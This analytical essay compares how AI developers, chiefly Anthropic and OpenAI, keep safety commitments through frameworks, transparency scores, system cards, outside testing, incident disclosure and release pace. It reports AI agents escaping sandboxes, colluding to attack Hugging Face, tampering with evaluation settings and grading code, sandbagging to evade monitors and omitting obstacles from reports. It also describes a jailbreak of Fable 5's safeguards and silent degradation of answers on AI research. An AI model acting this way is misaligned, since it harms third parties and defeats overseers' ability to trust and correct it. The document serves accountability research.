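The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 provide a broader test of whether companies keep their promises. Fifteen companies made them that year, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator.

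OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones. Anthropic did well, but so did companies with no safety mission.

On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. The worst-kept promise was to protect the weights of unreleased models, with an average score of 17%. That is eight of 48 possible points, based on three indicators for each of 16 companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon earned all eight between them, and the other 11 companies earned none.

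These figures measure documented compliance, which can differ a good deal from actual compliance. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some promises also made little sense for several signatories, which mostly do not develop models. Others were easy to keep, since an AI developer could hardly fail to "advance AI safety research" in some form. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify in advance what would count as evidence of compliance.

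### Frameworks as a legal duty

No law required Anthropic to publish its framework in 2023, so the decision revealed something about the company. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework meeting set criteria.

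Publishing a framework is now much weaker evidence of a safety mission than it used to be. It is more useful to compare what a company promises with what the law requires. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework and its voluntary commitments in a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. It says its roadmap gives the public much more detail than existing legislation requires.

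The laws may also encourage vagueness. If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will", and a company indifferent to safety will promise as little as the law allows. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it did not give the risk of fines as a reason. Legal caution could still explain some of the softer language across the industry, and it would affect companies with or without a safety mission.

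Anthropic counts these laws as a success for its policy, since it had hoped from the start that frameworks like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation. If its example helped bring them about, its mission has affected its rivals' conduct as well as its own. Comparing today's frameworks would then understate that effect, because every large developer now has to publish one.

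## Disclosure of evaluations and other facts about models

Outsiders learn the results of the tests in a safety framework only if the developer publishes them. The broadest measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced three times since 2023. (Foundation models are general-purpose models on which people build other products.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, a company earns a point by publishing a particular fact about its flagship model or how it manages that model, such as how much electricity the model's training used. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time before settling their differences.

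The average score was 41. The table gives the results for nine of the companies and separates the ten indicators on risks and mitigations (safeguards that a company adds after a model's main training) from the other 90. Those 90 include nine on computing power and five on properties of the training data, such as its size and languages.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) | Everything else (of 90) | Computing power (of 9) | Data properties (of 5) |
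|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | 68 | 9 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was still the latest on the project's website in late July 2026. The companies have already replaced the models it covers, which include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

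Anthropic's disclosures earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI's did, and 13 that OpenAI's did not. The two points Anthropic missed concerned the terms of its rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and what happens to training data when a user asks for deletion. Many of the 13 extra points were for its rules on acceptable use, its terms of access for researchers and its data on how people use Claude, including an analysis of a million consumer conversations. The two companies tied on risks and mitigations, so Anthropic's 11-point lead came from other categories.

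Anthropic wrote its own submission to the index in 2024 but not in 2025, although OpenAI, Google and Meta did. The index's researchers instead compiled Anthropic's answers from public sources, and Anthropic's staff then commented on them at length. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. The seven companies that wrote their own submissions averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25, partly because a company can reveal new facts in a submission. Anthropic might therefore have scored higher if it had written one, but a company strongly committed to openness in general would presumably have done so. Other companies lost interest too. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

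Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also recent. In 2023 it scored 36, below OpenAI's 48 and Meta's 54. Anthropic had the same mission then, so the mission alone cannot explain why it now leads both. Anthropic gained 10 points over the next two editions, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. The researchers replaced more than half of the indicators in 2025, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but the reversal in ranking is large.

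The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses and are not safety-branded developers. Businesses that build a model into their own products take on some of its risks and may want to know where its training data came from. IBM advertises its Granite models as trustworthy in this way. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as a seller to businesses, scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness.

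Disclosure also carries less risk for IBM. It put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, a tiny sum for a frontier developer, and a rival would learn little of value from the details. A frontier developer has more to lose by revealing how it trains its models. It may also face lawsuits over its training data, and Anthropic settled one such case, over copyright, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues note that the large American developers all ranked in the middle, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

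### Openness about danger

Readers can use the index to check whether a safety mission affects disclosure of tests for danger more than disclosure in general. Anthropic earned 70% of the points for risks and mitigations and 43% of the rest, while Google earned 30% and 42%. Anthropic was thus much more open than Google about risks and mitigations, and about as open on most other subjects. Writer, another developer, had the opposite pattern, with 40% of the points for risks and mitigations and 76% of the rest.

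This fits the hypothesis, but OpenAI shows the same pattern more strongly, at 70% and 31%. If a mission explains the difference, OpenAI's publishing habits still reflect that mission, even though the company dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement. Alternatively, both companies may publish danger tests because governments, journalists and prospective staff expect them to. There are also only ten indicators, so two or three points either way would change the pattern.

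The ten indicators cover ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. IBM earned its point for testing risks by reporting scores on subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse, which have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company can also earn a point for tests that outsiders cannot repeat, and only IBM released the code and prompts for its risk tests. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests of ability, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization of the questions.

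Anthropic's silence on computing power is harder to reconcile with its mission than its silence on training data. Outsiders who want to anticipate dangerous models need to know how much computing goes into them, and the EU's AI Act uses the amount as one sign that a model needs extra oversight. Anthropic earned none of the nine points for computing, not even the one for naming who supplied it, which nine of the 13 companies earned. Little had changed by June 2026, when *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release of Claude Mythos 5, described a lengthy system card but listed the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic is open about what its models might do but discloses little about how it makes them, the area where secrecy has the most commercial value.

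Scoring companies can change what they publish. Few companies had published evidence that they were keeping their promise to the White House to protect model weights. By the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies had described how they guard against theft, and some did so for the first time because the researchers had asked.

### System cards for flagship models

The index records whether a fact is public but not how useful it is. System cards, which can run to hundreds of pages, give a better idea of how thoroughly a developer tests its models and how candid it is about the results.

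OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the models the card describes, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic published its system card about as promptly. It announced its current flagship on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and commentators were reviewing the card two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

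Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known example of a late model card. Google released an experimental version of the model to the public in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. In the meantime, many people used Google's most capable model without any published account of its dangers. The label "experimental" made little difference to the risk, since anyone could use the model.

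| Developer and model | Timing of the card | Dangers covered | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Within two days of release | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour | METR, UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Day of release | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, misaligned behaviour | UK AI Security Institute; SecureBio published its own report |
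| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | About three weeks after first release | Listed the risks it considered | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Model card, but no technical report | Listed the risks it considered | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 (2025) | No credit for risk results at release | No credit for listing risks | None |

The last three rows draw mostly on the transparency index and describe models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what those companies publish now. Google DeepMind, for example, had the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI in the mid-2026 AI Safety Index. The comparison is current for the two companies with the most similar histories, and they differ very little in timing and range of dangers.

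A test for dangerous capabilities will understate what a model can do if the testers make little effort to draw them out. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance from it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts typically score about 22%.

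Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to complete a realistic project using Mythos 5.2, according to the card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One version of the task concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, although no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results. A trial like this is closer to what a real attacker would do than exam questions are, but it is slower and involves fewer people. The two methods are too different to show which company tried harder.

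Both companies reported that their tests were becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published with the previous flagship in September 2026, disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found similar admissions at the front of the next card. The new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) had also fallen during development, and OpenAI had adjusted their refusals in response.

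Anthropic measured the same problem. In 43% of the test conversations it examined, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credited the company with a serious effort to measure this but objected that the card barely describes how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the card makes it look safer than it is, and readers need to know the size of the effect to correct for it.

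Mowshowitz made the related complaint that Anthropic presents a great deal of data in the card and then judges that the model falls short of the next biological threshold, without saying what result would have changed that judgement. He agreed with the conclusion on biology but rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for automated research. OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for self-improvement under its own framework, and Mowshowitz praised it for saying so plainly. The two thresholds differ, so both companies' decisions could be right. Still, Anthropic was less ready than OpenAI to declare a threshold met, although a safety-branded developer would be expected to be at least as ready as its rival.

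Both companies also correct their cards publicly. Two days after Anthropic published the first version of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it listed a few small errors and revised its description of the safeguards on using the model for AI development. OpenAI (2026) kept a similar log for GPT-6 Astra and recorded in late September that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added results for the new versions.

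### Outside testers

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so it matters who else tests the model, for how long, and how freely they can publish. SecureBio gives an unusually full account of these conditions for its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It received access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. It chose its own methods and assessed its own work against a published standard for independent evaluators.

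SecureBio's main finding was a gap in the safeguards. OpenAI relies on both refusal training and classifiers. SecureBio asked the model to help get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas the previous pre-release models SecureBio had tested refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, but refusal training is useful if somebody gets past the classifiers.

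This episode is better evidence of independence than a tester's name in a system card, because SecureBio found something unwelcome, OpenAI changed the model, and the public could read about it by 2 December. It also shows that a company with a diluted safety mission can run a good outside test. OpenAI had done worse earlier in the year. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that a known problem was fixed, but outsiders could not check this.

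Anthropic uses some of the same testers. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could attack simulated computer networks, and METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 before Anthropic published that model's card on 1 September. METR's findings on automated research agreed with the company's view that the risk was low.

Anthropic's most distinctive step has been to let METR study the company as well as its models. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress. An estimate very close to that was awkward for a company about to release a new flagship model and sell shares to the public, but Anthropic let METR publish it after redacting much of the evidence.

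Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes beyond what a system card covers by discussing unreleased models and explaining the company's approach to redactions. Companies normally publish a system card only when they sell a model, so without reports like this one the public would hear nothing about dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally.

In all these cases, the developer decides when testers get access and which versions they see. Testers who publish harsh findings may worry that they won't be invited back, and a few days is not long to examine a complicated system. Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on these voluntary arrangements. Neither has given an outside body the right to inspect any model at any time, or to delay a release until it has finished its inspection.

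### Disclosure of incidents

Developers choose most of what goes into a system card, but an accident can force them to discuss something they would rather not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

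OpenAI deserves some credit for this investigation. An independent evaluator published details of the company's failure within about a month. A comparison of written policies would not have predicted this, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had no written procedure for reporting serious incidents to outsiders.

This incident could not realistically have been concealed, because the victim was another company. An incident that stays inside a developer's own systems is a better test of openness, and OpenAI has disclosed one of those too. In an account that Mowshowitz quoted in November, the company described how five agents ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Outsiders would have found this very hard to discover.

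Anthropic also disclosed escapes by its own agents, and it changed its published risk assessment as a result. In the Fable 5.1 card, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. Moving a rating by one step demands little of a company, but it connects an embarrassing event to a judgement that Anthropic must defend in later cards. OpenAI responded by building a new test. Its launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

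The 48% figure is a frank admission about a product already in use. The 0% figure is less informative, partly because it appeared in an advertisement for the new model. OpenAI had also found that this model was better than its predecessor at controlling what its visible reasoning revealed, and a model that stays within bounds because it recognises a test would also score 0%.

Counting disclosed incidents is an even less reliable way to compare developers, since the number depends on how much each company tests and how much it publishes:

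reported failures = tests run × failure rate × share of failures published

Suppose one developer runs 1,000 tests, its agents misbehave in 1% of them, and it reports all ten failures. Another runs 100 tests, its agents misbehave in 3% of them, and it reports all three failures. The second developer's record looks better even though its agents are more dangerous. A third developer with the same 3% failure rate could run 1,000 tests, find 30 failures and publish only three of them. Nobody could tell from the public record alone whether a developer that reported three failures had run few tests or withheld most of the failures it found.

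A developer that reports no escapes has not shown that its agents are safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since it may not publish any danger tests. Escape rates are more useful than counts because they account for how many tests a company ran, but only if the companies use the same test. An outside body that ran one test on every developer's agents, under the same conditions and with the right to publish the results, could tell whether developers differ in safety or in how openly they report results.

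## Release pace and restricted releases

Anthropic's case for building frontier models gives it reasons both to release them quickly and to delay. In practice, it has released models about as fast as OpenAI.

In the table, a flagship is any model that a developer presented in 2025 as its best for general use. Each date is when the company announced the first version the public could use, even if that version was experimental. The last column also includes smaller and cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Flash series, but excludes coding-only models and separate lines of downloadable models.

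| Developer | Flagship releases in 2025 | Number | Median gap | Median gap with smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | 5 | 66 days | 55 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | 5 | 73 days | 38 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) | 3 | 143 days | 48 days |
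| xAI | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) | 3 | 137 days | 72 days |
| Meta | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | 1 | None | None |

Anthropic released flagships about twice as often as Google or xAI, but its small lead over OpenAI depends on counting Sonnet 4.5 as a flagship. Sonnet 4.5 was a mid-sized model, but Anthropic advertised it as the best in the world for coding. Without it, Anthropic made four flagship releases with a median gap of 87 days, which is longer than OpenAI's. Google's median is based on only two gaps, of 48 and 238 days.

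Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release models at a similar pace in 2026. Anthropic upgraded its best public model six times in 350 days, or once every 58 days on average, going from Opus 4.5 through Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI upgraded its own five times in 341 days, or once every 68 days, going from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Counting GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, would lower OpenAI's average to 57 days. Both companies also took about 13 months to move up a full generation, from Claude 4 to Claude 5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

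Anthropic released seven models between 9 June and 9 November 2026. Three were flagships, and the other four were smaller models: Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

These counts don't measure how much each model improved on the last. A company that releases one far more capable model a year may take a greater risk than a company that releases six slightly better models, because users and testers have less chance to discover new abilities gradually.

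### Testing and internal use

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how long it tests a model before release. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's staff, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That much work could still fit into a short test, since twenty people working eight hours a day would put in 1,600 hours in ten working days.

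Developers also use new models themselves before anyone else can. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. By mid-July, Anthropic had a model that was better at AI research by this measure than the most capable one it sold.

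Delaying a release protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but it does little about a model that escapes from the developer's computers or speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic has begun to address the last of these dangers. Amodei said in November that the company would try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Fourteen days is about a fifth of the 69 days between Anthropic's last two flagship models, but the wait may slow the company by less than that, because staff can test the model and prepare it for sale in the meantime.

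### The first Claude model

Anthropic's oldest and best-known delay was in releasing its first Claude model, which it says it reserved for safety research in 2022. It did not put Claude on general sale until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

There is good evidence that the model existed. In April 2022, Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless conversational assistant, with results for models of up to 52 billion parameters. The evidence about motive is weaker because it comes mainly from the company's own account, published as it was starting to sell Claude. Anthropic was also a small company without a sales operation, and might have needed most of a year to launch a product anyway.

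It is also uncertain how much the company thought it was giving up by waiting. Before ChatGPT, nobody had shown that a chatbot could attract a mass audience, so the decision probably seemed a smaller sacrifice in 2022 than it does now. Still, a company interested only in growth would have had little reason to wait once it had a working assistant, and the delay fits the early policy, as supporters understood it, of not advancing the frontier.

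### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding *zero-day vulnerabilities*, which are software flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of them, mostly without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

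For example, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

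Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

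Anthropic was judging how dangerous its own product was, and a company can benefit from announcing that its model is too powerful to sell. But the patched flaws were real, and outsiders could check them. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the case for caution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

On 9 June, 63 days after the restriction began, Anthropic released a newer model under two names, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had gone from finding existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

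Anthropic had used the time to build better safeguards. In the final month, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. It also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slightly tricked a classifier would be more likely to get help with a harmless task than a dangerous one. The extra blocking made the product worse for legitimate programmers. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and said the change had real drawbacks for its relations with customers.

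### The government order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

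The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic complied but disputed the risk. It argued that the method worked only for a narrow, fairly harmless task, and that nobody had found a general way around the safeguards. It then tested other models on the same problems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit. If so, attackers could get the same help elsewhere while Fable 5 was offline.

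This is a strong argument about the flaws in the report, but a weaker one about Fable 5 as a whole, because officials could reasonably worry that one successful trick meant there were others. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company also ran the comparison itself, though it reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

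Some outside experts also opposed the order. Steptoe, a law firm, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the blanket restriction "highly questionable". It also cited an open letter in which security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 had gone back to some American organisations slightly earlier. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, said in a post quoted by Bove (2026) that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests.

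The government imposed the longest interruption to a flagship model in 2026, and Anthropic, which brands itself as a safety-focused developer, opposed it. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It still said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, which could delay some releases.

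### Caution and scarce computing power

A company might also hold a model back because it lacks the computing power to run it for everyone. Anthropic was evidently short of computing power in June. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that after two weeks subscribers would have to pay for each use of the model, until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it to subscriptions. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Selling Mythos Preview to the public in April might therefore have been impractical.

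OpenAI had the same difficulty in September. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because of heavy use of GPT-6 Astra, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This was a commercial restriction on a model OpenAI had already released, imposed while the company was discussing a slowdown on safety grounds. An outsider who saw only the closed sign-up page could easily have mistaken the restriction for a safety measure.

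A shortage of computing power explains why a company would limit how much people use a model better than it explains why the company would limit what they use it for. A company that was only short of computing power could have raised the price of Mythos Preview until demand fell. It would not have needed to choose customers who repair software, or to build classifiers that stop Fable 5 from helping with attacks. The choice of partners and the blocked requests are therefore better evidence of caution than the small number of users.

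Competition is harder to rule out as a motive for Fable 5's limits on AI research. The model originally gave worse answers to some questions on the topic without telling the user, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that researchers reacted furiously. Anthropic quickly changed the restriction so that the model would either refuse or pass the request to a weaker model, and tell the user which it had done. Slowing outsiders' AI research could reduce the danger of runaway progress, but it also handicaps Anthropic's rivals, while its own researchers could use unreleased models.

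The decision to keep Model 2 private is similarly ambiguous. Mowshowitz listed several plausible reasons for it, including that the model was too specialised for customers, that it was too dangerous, and that releasing it would help others move faster.

### Delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also restricted and delayed models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. As with Fable 5, the pressure came from outside the company.

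In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, Heath reported. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company said it was slowing both the development and release of new models. By 28 August, ten days after news of the pause, OpenAI was training a more powerful model. Lotz writes that it delayed its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

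Google has no comparable case of publicly holding back a flagship model over its dangers, though it may have delayed models privately. The long gap before Gemini 3 Pro could reflect caution, technical trouble or a decision to keep improving the older model, and the release date is not enough to tell which.

Anthropic differs from OpenAI mainly in what prompted its delays. OpenAI stopped after its own models had broken out, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before anyone had misused it, and Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay he announced in November. One would expect a company with a safety mission to act before an accident, although OpenAI's accidents had by then warned every developer.

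### Support for a coordinated slowdown

Several leaders of frontier developers said in 2026 that they would accept slower progress, usually on condition that others slowed down too. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that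 by 2026 an extra year or two would be useful.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's. Limiting the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the remaining step would need agreement with authoritarian governments. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked the American government for an exemption.

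OpenAI's position was similar. Altman told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). In November he told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong case" that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. It also said that continuing to build smarter AI was imperative.

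Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to leaving the remedy to Amodei, whose company was winning the race. A rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support, since one advantage he claims for coordination is that developers would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both a sincere company and a market leader with no interest in safety would want such a rule.

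A company's actions before its rivals agree are more informative. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 added in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that dozens had moved in earlier months, and that the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

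Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead, but it looks smaller given the recent acceleration of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company that paused for six weeks and worked for the other 46 would make about as much progress in a year as in 92 weeks at the old rate.

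Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, but the rise makes it harder to treat the delay as a clear financial sacrifice.

Amodei still rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's record is mixed and that its strategy encourages others both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first, although he thinks the leader has more influence. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep part of the benefit it claims to get from being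 at the frontier.

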